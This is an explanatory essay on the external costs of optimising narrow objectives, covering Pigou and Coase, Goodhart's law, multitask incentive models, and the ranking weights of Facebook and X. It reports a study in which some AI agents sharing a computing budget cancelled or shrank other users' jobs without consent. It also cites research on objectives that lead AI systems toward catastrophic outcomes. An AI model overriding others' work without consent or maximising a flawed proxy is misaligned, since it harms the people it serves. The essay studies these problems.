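# External costs of optimising for engagement or efficiency, and ways to limit what is optimised

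## Objectives, proxies and external costs

Optimisation means choosing the option that scores best on a stated measure. Social media companies use it to decide which posts each person sees, logistics companies to plan routes, and warehouses to set the pace of work. The measure is usually narrow because it has to be computable, and an option can score very well while harming people whose interests the measure omits. Economists call this kind of harm an external cost, or a negative externality, and have argued for a century about how to deal with it.

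Much of the current argument concerns engagement and efficiency. Critics say that feeds built to maximise clicks and viewing time make politics more hostile and keep attention on a few accounts. They also say that when companies pursue speed and savings, part of the saving comes from shifting costs to workers, neighbours or the environment. Proposed remedies include charges for harm, hard limits, outside audits and reversible systems. The disagreement is partly about evidence and partly about what the words mean.

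### The parts of an optimisation problem

Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023), in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, break an optimisation problem into decision variables, an objective and constraints. The decision variables are whatever the decision-maker can set. The objective is the quantity to maximise or minimise. A constraint is a limit, such as a budget or a legal minimum, that the solution must satisfy even if breaking it would improve the objective. Carissimo and Korecki (2023), in *Limits of Optimization*, define optimisation as picking from a set of objects the one that scores highest on an objective function. Neither account specifies which objective to use. Specifying one is a value judgement, as Laufer and colleagues stress, and so is leaving something out of it.

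An invented office shows how the parts fit together. In the example of Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2025), in *Rethinking Optimization*, a company wants its staff to waste less time at the water cooler, so it gives each of $N$ employees one of $k$ time slots. The decision variable $x_{ij}$ is 1 if employee $i$ has slot $j$ and 0 if not. Write $n_j$ for the number of people in slot $j$, $L_j(n_j)$ for the cost of the delay they cause one another, and $\Gamma_j$ for the slot's capacity. The company then solves

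$$\min \sum_{j=1}^{k} L_j(n_j) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{j=1}^{k} x_{ij} = 1 \text{ for every } i, \quad n_j \le \Gamma_j \text{ for every } j.$$

In words: make total delay as small as possible, give everyone exactly one slot, and overfill none.

Suppose a company has four employees and two slots, each with room for all four, and the delay cost of a slot is the square of the number of people in it. Splitting the employees evenly has a delay cost of 4 + 4 = 8, while putting all four in one slot has a delay cost of 16, so the company splits them up. But people also talked in the queue, so Nokhiz and colleagues include a term in the objective for every pair of employees. It adds a cost $C$ if the two are in different slots and subtracts a benefit $B$ if they share one. The even split separates four pairs and keeps two together, for a total of $8 + 4C - 2B$. Using one slot gives $16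 - 6B$. When $B + C$ exceeds 2, the best schedule puts all four in the same slot, even though the company wanted to avoid crowding.

Even with the repair, an employee's enjoyment of the chat counts only if it raises output, because $B$ in the example stands for what the conversation is worth to the company, such as new ideas.

### Proxies, engagement and efficiency

Companies can seldom compute what they want, so they optimise a proxy, a measurable quantity used in its place, such as clicks instead of value to the reader. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* gives practical reasons why a proxy differs from the goal. The measure has to be available in time and cheap enough to compile. Journal editors, for example, cannot know whether a study will replicate when they decide whether to accept it. Competition widens the gap, because people who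 benefit from a good score try to raise the score itself. This is the mechanism behind Goodhart's law, the rule of thumb that a measure stops being useful once it becomes a target.

A proxy that has tracked its target well in the past may still be unsafe to maximise. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states formally that a measure $M$ may correlate with the real target $V$ in past data, yet the policy with the highest expected $M$ need not be the one with the highest expected $V$. For example, the much-clicked articles a newspaper has already run may well be its better ones, but the most clickable article anyone could write may be a misleading headline with nothing under it. The paper adds that not every proxy becomes harmful and that pushing harder on one does not always make the target worse, since the effect depends on the measure, the available choices and the setting.

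In social media, the proxy is engagement, which *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) defines as an action that a user takes on an item, such as a click, like, comment or retweet. The definition includes continuous measures such as watch time. An engagement objective rewards a system for producing more of this activity. Many users seem to regret the time they spend on these platforms. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) traces the problem to the assumption behind this objective, that what users do reveals what they want. On this account, a platform that sincerely wanted its users to be happy could make the same mistake, so bad incentives are not the whole explanation.

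An efficiency objective rewards more output, speed or revenue per unit of paid input, so it leaves out inputs that a company uses without paying for them. An airport, for example, pays for fuel and staff but not for the quiet it uses up in nearby streets. CORE Econ's economics textbook unit *Market successes and failures* calls this a missing market, in which the firm treats the input as if its price were zero. A company can therefore improve its measured efficiency either by getting more out of each paid hour or by using more of something it gets free.

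### Pigou and Coase

In *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), the economist Arthur Pigou compared two returns on the same investment. The private net product is what reaches the investor. The social net product also counts what reaches everybody else, good or bad. The two diverge when someone providing a paid service incidentally harms other people who cannot make the provider compensate them. Factory smoke in a large town, for example, damages buildings and vegetables, and households pay for extra washing and lighting. None of this appears in the factory's accounts, so an owner who goes by the accounts will make more smoke than one who had to pay these costs. Pigou's best-known remedy was a tax.

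Coase (1960) argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* that asking how to stop A from harming B overlooks the harm that stopping A does to A, and that the question should be which harm is worse. His example is a cattle-raiser beside an unfenced farm. Two steers destroy 3 tons of crops a year, three destroy 6, and a ton sells for $1, so the third steer costs $3 in crops. If the law makes the cattle-raiser liable, he pays that $3 and keeps the third steer only if the meat is worth it. If he is not liable, the farmer would offer him up to $3 to cut the herd back to two, and he forgoes that money if he keeps the third steer. Forgoing $3 affects his decision as much as paying $3, so the herd is the same size under either law.

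The law does change who ends up poorer. Suppose the third steer is worth keeping and a fourth is not. If the cattle-raiser is liable, he bears the $6 of lost crops; otherwise the farmer does. Removing liability leaves the total cost unchanged in this example, but it is still cost shifting, which means lowering one party's measured costs by moving them to another, whether or not total costs fall.

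All of that holds only if bargaining is free, an assumption Coase called very unrealistic. People have to find each other, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that the other side keeps to it. Medema (2020) explains in *The Coase Theorem at Sixty* that Coase never intended to propose a theorem, and that costless bargaining was little more than a convenient fiction for exposing the weakness of Pigou's approach. The reciprocal point does not depend on that fiction. "External" describes where a cost falls, and ending that cost will also impose a cost on somebody.

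### Losses of other kinds

An internality is a cost that people impose on themselves through choices they would not endorse on reflection. To try to measure one, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (*Digital addiction*, 2026) tracked the phones of about 2,000 American adults in 2020. One randomly chosen group earned $2.50 for every hour they cut from their social media use over three weeks. They cut 56 minutes a day, and six weeks after the payments stopped they were still 12 minutes a day below the control group, a sign of habit. Another group got a tool for setting their own daily limits. With no reward for doing so, 89% of them used it, and the group's average use fell by 22 minutes a day. Allcott and colleagues fitted an economic model to these results and estimated that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use, or 48 minutes a day.

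That percentage depends on the model, and the participants, recruited through Facebook advertisements, were not representative of American adults. The percentage also does not show how widely the effect varied. For 22% of participants, it was under ten minutes a day. Overuse also does not mean that people would be better off without the product. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that time spent simply measures what people want.

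Other losses reach people only through prices, and economists do not count these as external costs. When railways took business from canals, the canals' backers treated their own losses as a reason to refuse the railways permission. Pigou called this reasoning fallacious, because customers gain whatever the old producers lose through a lower price. Jean-Jacques Laffont's definition of externalities, which the Cato Institute cites as today's formal one, covers only effects on third parties that do not work through the price system. Like the canals' losses, a shop's loss of customers to a rival with faster deliveries is not an external cost, though the loss is real and there may be good reasons to help the shop.

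A badly chosen objective can also hurt whoever sets it. If staggered water breaks stop colleagues from sharing ideas and output drops, the company bears the loss and has a strong reason to fix the problem once it notices. That incentive is missing when the cost is external, because the harm falls on someone other than the party who could stop it.

Nokhiz and colleagues draw this distinction less sharply. They start with the objective as the organisation wrote it, list everyone the decision affects and what they want, and then look for the cause of the harm. They distinguish ignorance (the water cooler), error (a hiring tool that learns from biased past decisions) and a fixation on immediate interests (discounts to lift one quarter's sales). They then quantify the harm, for instance by cost-benefit analysis, and decide where the organisation should account for it, whether in daily operations,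 rules, monitoring or long-term strategy. They provide worked formulas but report no trial in a real organisation, and they concede that a single case can fall under different causes depending on the organisation's priorities.

A firm may know that it is harming outsiders and continue for years because doing so is profitable. The firm is not making an error, and it is short-sighted only if it eventually bears the cost itself. CORE Econ treats such cases as typical: those who cause the harm usually profit from it, and the powerful ones can block laws that would make them pay.

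### Three cases

What counts as an "externality" depends on who counts as an outsider. For Pigou, the harm falls on people other than the contracting parties, so changing their contract cannot cure it. The economist James Meade defined the term much more broadly in 1973. His definition, quoted in the textbook chapter *Theory of externalities* (2012), covers appreciable damage to people who were "not fully consenting parties" to the decision that led to it. According to the chapter, this includes situations that other writers prefer to call something else.

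Suppose a woman has no social media account but lives among neighbours whose feeds have made them angrier at the other party. She has no contract with the platform, nobody compensates her, and the harm does not come through prices. If feeds do have this effect, which is an empirical question, the cost is external on either reading. Bargaining will not fix it, because she would have to reach an agreement with the company and millions of its users.

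A user who regrets an hour of scrolling is a party to the arrangement and chose to keep scrolling, so on the strict reading his lost hour is an internality, not an external cost. On Meade's wording, one could argue that it is also an external cost, because he had no say in the design features that stretched ten minutes into sixty. Allcott and colleagues recount that a Los Angeles jury moved partly in this direction in March 2026, when it found Meta and Google negligent in the design of their platforms and awarded $6 million. Even on the strict reading, his overuse has an external cost if it makes staying off the platform less attractive for his friends, who then use it more as well.

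A warehouse worker's injury is harder to classify. She signed a contract and is paid a wage, so on the strict reading the injury is not an externality, though it may be a bad bargain or a breach of duty. Pigou's example from factory labour fits this reading, because the harm he counted when women worked just before and after giving birth was to their children's health. But if the employer knew how often the required pace injures people and did not tell her, she agreed to the job without agreeing to the risk, and had no chance to ask for more pay because of it. CORE Econ lists the 2013 collapse of the Rana Plaza building in Dhaka, which killed more than 1,100 garment workers, among the negative externalities of firms' activities, and suggests that the workers lacked an enforceable right to be safe at work. Nokhiz and colleagues go further and class employees as external whenever the objective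 excluded their goals and they had no direct influence on the process. That seems too loose, because almost any unwelcome instruction from a manager could then create an externality.

From here on, "external cost" and "negative externality" mean a cost of a decision that falls on someone who took no part in it and is not compensated for it. The undisclosed injury risk qualifies, but a risk that the worker knew about and that her wage covers does not. The regretted hour is still an internality, because the user can see the time passing, whereas the worker cannot see an injury rate. The two cases become more alike if a platform hides something its users would want to know. Anyone who prefers Pigou's stricter sense can call the worker's injury cost shifting, which does not require a third party, since the employer's cost per parcel goes down while her medical bills go up.

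## The argument that narrow optimisation harms those it leaves out

Critics of engagement and efficiency objectives often go straight from "the objective ignores these people" to "the objective harms these people". That is too quick, since a chess program ignores everybody and harms nobody. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. The objective omits something that matters to other people.
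2. The omitted thing competes with the objective for resources or attention.
3. Stronger optimisation therefore leaves less of it.
4. The people who lose cannot cheaply bargain, leave or sue.

If all four premises hold, optimisation imposes a cost on outsiders and the optimiser faces no pressure to stop. If any premise fails, the harm may never appear or may correct itself. Economists and computer scientists have proved versions of parts of this argument, but under assumptions that may not hold for a real feed or warehouse.

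### What an objective omits

Some omissions occur because goals are hard to write down. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares the designer of an AI system with someone drafting a contract. Both have to put what they want into terms that will guide another party's behaviour, and those terms leave some of it out.

Other omissions suit the organisation that makes them. Overdorf, Kulynych and colleagues (2018), in *Questioning the assumptions behind fairness solutions*, discuss the navigation app Waze, which reportedly sent drivers down streets unfit for heavy traffic. Waze had no explicit way of hearing from residents who did not use the app. Overdorf and colleagues object to treating such harms as accidents of poor design.

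Adding a missing item to the objective may not be enough to protect it. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) imagine an AI agent that runs a restaurant kitchen and whose objective includes both meals served and customer satisfaction. If the objective gives satisfaction too little weight, the agent's best plan may be to buy the cheapest ingredients, serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely. Cross and colleagues prove that such objectives exist, but not that anyone is likely to build one. Still, the argument's premise should cover what an objective undervalues as well as what it omits.

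The best objection is that reputation and competition give a narrow optimiser reason to consider the interests it leaves out. A company that cares only about profit may treat outsiders decently because mistreating them would lose it customers or bring fines, and a rival can win business by behaving better. *MemeEconomy* (2026) offers some support from a tournament in which AI agents competed for karma and removals could set them back. The two agents that relied most on the harmful strategy finished ninth and tenth. Their gains were also the least steady, with an average gain per round of about 0.3 times its standard deviation, compared with more than 2 times for two of the top three. But different models played the different strategies, which may explain part of the gap.

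*An unethical optimization principle* (Beale, Battey and colleagues, 2020) analyses what happens when a strategy carries a penalty that the system choosing it does not account for. The paper defines a strategy as unethical if stakeholders may later punish the company for using it, for instance through fines or boycotts. Its example is a 2018 British newspaper report that several car insurers quoted appreciably higher premiums for a fictitious "Mohammed Smith" than for a "John Smith" with identical details.

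A pricing system in their model picks the strategy with the highest apparent return. The true return is lower by the amount of any later penalty, give or take some forecasting error. Suppose that ethical and unethical strategies are equally good once the penalties are counted. Then the unethical ones must look better beforehand, by the size of the penalty, and the system will pick them more often than their numbers warrant. Write $\eta$ for the share of available strategies that are unethical and $p_U$ for the chance that the system picks one. Beale and colleagues measure the bias with an odds ratio:

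$$\Upsilon = \frac{p_U}{1-p_U} \div \frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$$

If 5% of the strategies are unethical and the ratio is 10, the system has about a 35% chance of choosing an unethical one, compared with 5% if it picked at random.

The ratio depends on how many strategies the system tries and on how their returns vary. If returns follow a bell curve, the chance of an unethical choice approaches 100% as the number of strategies grows, however small $\eta$ is. If returns have fat tails, meaning that a few strategies earn vastly more than the rest, the ratio levels off. In one example, it levels off at a harmless 1.4 if unethical returns are 5% more variable than ethical ones, and at a worrying 17 if they are 50% more variable.

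This only partly answers the reputation objection. A company that foresees the fine can subtract it from the apparent return, and then the bias disappears. But Beale and colleagues define "unethical" by the risk of a penalty, so a harm that nobody will ever punish counts as ethical in their model. External costs often go unpunished. The same selection effect should apply to them wherever pushing a cost onto others makes a strategy more profitable, and the company will have no fine to learn from.

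### Competition for the same hours

Optimising for an objective can harm what it leaves out only when the two compete for the same time, money or screen space, and most things left out do not. The standard model of this competition comes from the economics of pay. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses a dispute about paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters thought teachers would work harder, while opponents thought they would drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing.

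In the model, a teacher divides effort between basic skills, which a test measures, and higher-order thinking, which nothing measures. Let $B_1$ and $B_2$ be what a little more of each is worth to the school, and let $k$ be the amount of higher-order teaching that the teacher gives up for each extra unit of basic skills. If the test is perfectly accurate, the best bonus per unit of basic skills is

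$$\alpha = B_1 - kB_2.$$

If both kinds of teaching are worth 1, the school should pay a bonus of 1 when $k = 0$, because the two do not compete. When $k = 0.5$, it should pay 0.5, because each extra unit of basic-skills teaching displaces half a unit of the other kind. When $k = 1$, it should pay no bonus. If teachers dislike risk, the school should also reduce any positive bonus when the test is inaccurate.

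Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a starker result for someone hiring a builder to renovate a house. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time but not whether he takes care, and a job done without any care is worthless. The builder will do a certain amount of work for a flat fee and doesn't mind how he divides it between speed and care. Any bonus for speed then leads him to put all his effort into speed. The best contract therefore has no bonus, even though the owner wants the job finished on time and can easily check whether it is.

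Some business practice fits the theory, though other explanations are possible. Holmstrom and Milgrom report that franchisees of chains such as McDonald's and Burger King kept at least 90% of their sales after royalties, while managers of near-identical company-owned stores typically got no explicit bonus for sales or profit. A franchisee owns the store's long-term value and will look after it, whereas a hired manager with a large sales bonus might let it run down.

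The multitask model gives good reason to think that rewards divert effort. Its remedy, a smaller bonus, works only if whoever sets the reward also bears the loss from what gets neglected, as the school, the homeowner and the burger chain all do.

The two tasks may also help each other, which makes $k$ negative in the formula. If each unit of basic skills brings half a unit of higher-order thinking with it, the best bonus rises to 1.5. Children who read fluently can discuss harder books, and clear aisles make a warehouse both faster and safer. Such cases are the best objection to the claim that the omitted thing competes with the objective, and no general theory can settle how often they occur. But the easy improvements run out. Once the aisles are clear, the next gain in speed may have to come from people moving faster, which can make the warehouse less safe.

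### What happens as the pressure rises

Suppose an organisation has ten hours to divide between a good it measures and a good it does not. If it spends $a$ hours on the measured good and $b$ hours on the other, the true value is $\sqrt{a} + \sqrt{b}$, so the first hour spent on either good is worth more than the tenth. The organisation starts at $a = 2$ and tries to raise $a$.

| Hours on a | Hours on b | Value from a | Value from b | True value |
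|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 1.41 | 2.83 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.83 | 1.41 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 0.00 | 3.16 |

For the first three hours, the measure and the true value rise together. Someone who reviewed the policy at $a = 5$ would correctly call it a success and probably recommend more of it. By $a = 8$, the whole gain in true value is gone. The last hour lowers the true value by 0.84, more than three times what the first three hours added. The measure rises throughout, so an organisation that looks only at its measure would not see the loss.

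Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general version of this argument. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and gives a machine an objective that includes only some of them. The person wants more of every attribute, but increasing any of them uses up a limited resource, and each has a minimum value. Their first theorem is that if the machine settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the machine could reduce it and spend the freed resource on something its objective counts, so it would not have finished optimising.

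Being at the floor need not be a disaster. Their second theorem covers the cases where, for any chosen level, true value ends up at or below that level if the floor under some omitted attribute is low enough. This holds for every incomplete objective exactly when the problem meets a condition called compactness. Roughly, compactness means that pushing the world far enough in any direction either becomes impossible or lowers true value below any chosen level.

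The paper's example is a content feed whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. They include only the first two in the objective because these are easier to measure. In the simulation, true value rises for a while, levels off and then falls, whichever two attributes the objective includes. The simulation uses no data from a real feed.

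The theorems assume, rather than prove, that every attribute competes for the same limited resource. They also describe where optimisation ends up, but not how long it takes to get there. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* adds two more objections. One concerns the lowest level to which a neglected attribute can fall. Neth imagines a world with 2 units of happiness and 2 of beauty, for a total value of 4, and an optimiser that counts only happiness. It drives beauty to zero and happiness to about 4.25, so the total rises slightly. This happens because some resources were idle at the start, and using them raised happiness by more than beauty fell. From a start of 3 and 3, the same optimiser lowers the total from 6 to 4.25.

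Neth also objects that compactness excludes any case in which there is a limit to how bad things can get. Optimising the wrong measure can clearly do harm in those cases too. The theorem therefore misses some harmful cases, and even where it applies it does not always guarantee harm. It is better read as a precise account of one way optimisation can go wrong than as a forecast.

Goodhart's law raises a similar question about how far to optimise. According to *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), Goodhart noticed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control, and Strathern later gave the law its familiar wording. In the results that *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes, whether selecting harder for high scores helps depends on how often the measure is wildly wrong compared with how often an option is exceptionally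 good. If huge errors are comparatively rare, most of the top-scoring options are good, and selecting harder continues to help. If huge errors are common, most of the top scores are errors, and selecting harder achieves nothing or makes the result worse.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives conditions under which a sufficiently capable AI system with a fixed objective about outcomes will tend to cause a catastrophe, while random or simple behaviour stays safe. For example, an AI system that maintained the software for an electricity grid by acting at random would struggle to get a single change accepted. Under the same conditions, limiting the system's capability by the right amount produces valuable results, so more optimisation is harmful only past a certain point.

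A defender of narrow optimisation can accept all this and reply that the gains may exceed the harm. Neth gives a simple case in which two goods share 5 units of a resource, the objective counts only the second good, and a unit of the second is worth twice as much as a unit of the first. Each unit the optimiser moves from the first good to the second destroys 1 of value and creates 2, so maximising the incomplete objective also maximises the true one. Much economic growth presumably works this way, and condemning every objective that omits something would mean condemning nearly all organised work.

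The reply is right about the total, but the total doesn't show who gets what. In the ten-hour example, suppose the measured good goes to a company's customers and the unmeasured one to its neighbours. Between $a = 2$ and $a = 5$, the total rises by 0.23, but the neighbours' benefit falls from 2.83 to 2.24. The neighbours lose from the first hour, even while the total is rising. The customers gain enough to compensate them and still come out ahead, but whether the neighbours receive that compensation depends on whether they can demand it.

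### Bargaining, leaving and suing

The best objection to the claim that the losers are stuck with their losses is that they can bargain, as Coase's farmer could with the cattle-raiser. The neighbours could pay the company to leave them some hours of $b$. Bargaining can help them even if it is not free or perfect. Residents can bargain through associations and workers through unions, and a company may prefer a settlement to a long dispute.

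People living on the streets Waze used as shortcuts had few of these options. They could leave only by moving house, and the drivers changed from day to day, which made it hard to bargain with them. Overdorf and colleagues report that some residents instead falsely reported road closures and heavy traffic on their own streets so that the app would send drivers elsewhere. This takes little effort, but it is sabotage rather than bargaining, and it probably moves some of the cars to another street whose residents don't do the same.

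Giving everyone an AI agent to negotiate for them might one day make bargaining easier. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested something close to this in 77 scenarios where several users needed the same limited resource: a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a shared order or booking, or a queue for merging code before a deadline. In some runs, a single coordinator agent served all the users. In others, each user had a separate agent, with or without a way for the agents to message each other.

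The separate agents did worse for the group than the coordinator in all four settings, even when they could talk. When agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 shared a computing budget, they achieved 30% of the best possible value with a message channel and 7% without one, while the coordinator achieved 64%. The gap was smaller in the merge queue, where the separate agents achieved 81% and the coordinator 92%. With shared orders and bookings, the coordinator honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams that could talk.

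Much of the trouble was mundane. As teams sharing the computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10%. In the group orders and bookings, the user's request was nearly always sent to the agent that made the final commitment, but it had reached that agent's working context by then in only 47% to 67% of runs. At the clinic, where agents could also see shared patient notes, four of the five models did as well or better without the message channel. Some agents also interfered with other users' work. When sharing the computing budget, GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Runs with this kind of interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, which is a small example of a group gaining at someone's expense.

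Paliskara and colleagues did not test Coase's claim, which is about legal rights that people can trade. They also studied agents rather than people, and the agents' shortcomings may be temporary. Still, the result shows that an open channel is far from enough to produce a working bargain, even when every affected party has a representative and communication is free.

It also shows that how agents are organised matters more than how many there are. Adding a team lead told to rank jobs by value lifted teams of four and eight above the coordinator on the computing budget. At the clinic, stricter booking rules and an instruction to act on information from other callers raised the Opus 5 team's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. Better rules can evidently achieve much of what bargaining does not. But each of these rules came from someone who could see the whole group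 and wanted it to do well, and a resident on a Waze shortcut cannot count on the company to look after the whole group in that way.

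## Engagement and user approval as objectives

When someone opens a feed, software chooses a few dozen posts from thousands of candidates by giving each one a score. A model first predicts how likely this particular user is to like the post, reply to it, repost it and so on. The software then multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, write the score as

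$$S = \sum_k w_k p_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the predicted probability of action $k$ and $w_k$ is its weight. The probabilities are forecasts, and data can prove them wrong. The weights are the company's decision about how much each action should count.

Suppose a user follows a zoo that has posted a photo of a newborn otter and a columnist who has posted a jibe at the party the user votes for. The user would probably enjoy the photo and might argue with the columnist. The table scores both posts using weights that X, formerly Twitter, has published for likes, reposts and replies. A like counts 0.5 and a repost counts 1 in both years, but X cut the weight of a reply from 13.5 to 5.

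| | Otter photo | Jibe |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 30% | 5% |
| Chance of a repost | 2% | 2% |
| Chance of a reply | 1% | 3% |
| Score with the 2023 weights | 0.305 | 0.450 |
| Score with the August 2026 weights | 0.220 | 0.195 |

The jibe wins in 2023 and the otter wins in 2026, although the posts and the user are the same.

X's formula also subtracts points for predicted displeasure. In August 2026 the weight on tapping "not interested" was −43.2, so a 1% chance of that tap would take 0.43 off a post's score, about twice the otter post's total. But every term describes something the viewer may do, so the formula leaves out the people the jibe insults and anyone affected by the viewer's mood afterwards.

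### Facebook's meaningful social interactions

In late 2017 Facebook's users were commenting, liking and resharing less than before, according to internal documents that Metz described for CNN Business. Facebook responded in early 2018 with a metric called "meaningful social interactions". Adam Mosseri, then head of the News Feed, said publicly that Facebook would predict which posts people might want to interact with their friends about, and show those higher up.

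*How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a summary of leaked documents, lists some of the weights used in January 2018: a like earned a post 1 point, a reshare 5, and a text comment 15 to 30, depending on its length. The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* revealed that emoji reactions such as "love" and "angry" had counted five times as much as a like since 2017. None of these weights depended on whether a comment was friendly or furious.

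Hagey and Horwitz (2021) reported in The Wall Street Journal that BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook in the autumn of 2018 that the most divisive posts were going viral, which gave publishers a reason to make more of them. His example was a BuzzFeed list of things that white people supposedly say. It drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race, while posts about animals and self-care did poorly. Peretti had a commercial interest, and one post is only anecdotal evidence. Still, his complaint suggests that Facebook's ranking weights also influence what people write, an effect that comparing two existing posts cannot capture.

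Facebook defended the change by arguing that partisan divisions have older causes, as reported in Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*. The Cato Institute objected to the focus on angry emojis. "Love" carried the same weight and people used it 25 to 30 times as often, so the extra points mostly went to posts that people loved. That is a fair point about the total, but a post that drew a hundred angry faces still got five times the credit of one that drew a hundred likes. Facebook cut the weight of a reaction to one and a half likes in 2020, as The Hill's *Facebook formula gave anger five times weight of likes, documents show* recounts, and later gave "angry" no weight.

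### X's published weights

X's code is a better source than leaked documents because anyone can read it, though the company withholds some parts, including the systems that use its AI model Grok to predict rule-breaking. In the formula Twitter first published in March 2023, a reply counted as much as 27 retweets, according to NYU CSMaP's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* The file changed soon afterwards, which shows how quickly a list of weights can go out of date.

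The August 2026 release was much fuller. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) lists a weight of 4 for following the author, 5 for quoting the post or sending it in a private message, and 20 for copying its link. Muting the author has a weight of −58.8 and reporting the post −234. Many readers divided 234 by the like weight of 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X corrected them in a note added the next day. The weights multiply predicted probabilities, and a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so on an average post the report term changes the score less than half as much as the like term. Part of the difference between the weights therefore corrects for how rare an action is and does not reflect a value judgement.

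*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the code, describes several adjustments that X makes to the sum to get the final score. X multiplies the score by 0.75 if the user does not follow the author. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score and a third post keeps 43.75%, down to a minimum of 25% for later posts. A last step spreads out similar posts. X therefore gives up some predicted engagement for variety, at least in the short run.

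X has continued to change the weights. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, an unofficial reading of code released after November 24, Mick gives the weight of a like as 0.708 and that of "not interested" as −55.72. The released code also checks whether a post has been labelled as fishing for replies. According to X's description of the label, predicted replies to such a post do not count in its ranking, though Mick could not confirm that X has switched this on.

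Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, said in August that angry replies had been causing people to see more of the content that angered them, and that the reply predictor was the largest contributor to "ragebait". 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes him as saying that X boosted the reply predictor 15-fold for posts by friends, which cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. Only his statement supports the claimed drop. The published code shows a smaller boost, adding 15 to the usual reply weight of 5 when the user and the author follow each other, which makes the weight four times as large. With that boost, the otter photo would score 0.37 if a friend had posted it.

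X still appears to optimise for use. In October 2026 Elon Musk announced models that better predict how long people will view a post and which posts they will read to the end. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* notes that Musk did not say existing signals would be removed, and that he boasted of record "user active seconds". Finishing a long post is probably a better sign of its value than a tap, but people also read to the end of things that infuriate them.

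### How longer sessions can be worth less

Kleinberg and colleagues compare the problem to a host refilling a bowl of potato chips at a party. A guest who empties the bowl may be hoping that nobody refills it, but a host who judges by the empty bowl will bring more. If the bowl had held salad, the host would have been right to bring more. Their model shows when a well-meaning platform makes the same mistake as the host with the chips, by treating high engagement as a sign that users want more.

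In the model, a user has a reflective self, whose preferences count as the real ones, and an impulsive self that reaches for the next item. While the reflective self is interested, each item is worth $\bar{v}$ on average. Viewing it costs $W$, the value of whatever the user would otherwise be doing. After each item the interest survives with probability $q$. Once it has gone, the user gains nothing more but may not leave at once, because each item has a probability $p$ of pulling the impulsive self on to the next. The expected number of items viewed, $T$, and the expected net value to the user, $S$, are

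$$E[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad E[S] = \frac{\bar{v}-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}.$$

(Here $S$ is the user's gain, not a post's score.) If the net value would be negative, the reflective self stays off the platform, and both numbers are zero.

Take $W = 1$ and $\bar{v} = 2$, and let the platform change its content.

| Content | $q$ | $p$ | Items viewed | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
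| At the start | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| More interesting | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| More compulsive | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| As compulsive as the user will put up with | 0.8 | 0.833 | 10 | 0 |

A session of ten items can be worth 10 or nothing, and a platform that measures only session length cannot tell which. If the platform makes the content any more compulsive than in the last row, the user quits. The company sees engagement climb steadily and then collapse without warning, as when a heavy user one day deletes their account.

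People often value the content that pulls them in, and Kleinberg and colleagues include this case in their model. Engagement and value then rise together at first but later diverge, and the user's net value is zero at the point where engagement is highest. This theoretical result depends on assuming that the reflective self knows best. It undermines the inference from "people use it" to "people are better off". However, the loss falls on users themselves, so it is an internality rather than an external cost.

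### What Twitter's users saw and what they wanted

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, looked for this gap on a real feed. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users and recorded, through each person's browser, the first ten tweets the engagement-based ranking would have shown them. They also collected the ten latest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants rated all the tweets, mixed together in random order. The design holds constant whom people follow, which most earlier work on angry tweets and engagement did not do.

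The engagement feed showed angrier, more hostile tweets than the chronological feed. Milli and colleagues report the differences in standard deviations (SD) of the chronological feed's ratings. Tweet authors' anger was 0.47 SD higher overall and 0.75 SD higher in political tweets. Partisanship and hostility towards the reader's political opponents were each 0.24 SD higher. After reading the tweets the algorithm chose, people felt 0.17 SD worse about the other side and slightly better about their own. As the researchers expected, the feed made readers a little happier, but it unexpectedly made them angrier, sadder and more anxious too. It seems to select for emotion generally, and for anger much more than for other emotions.

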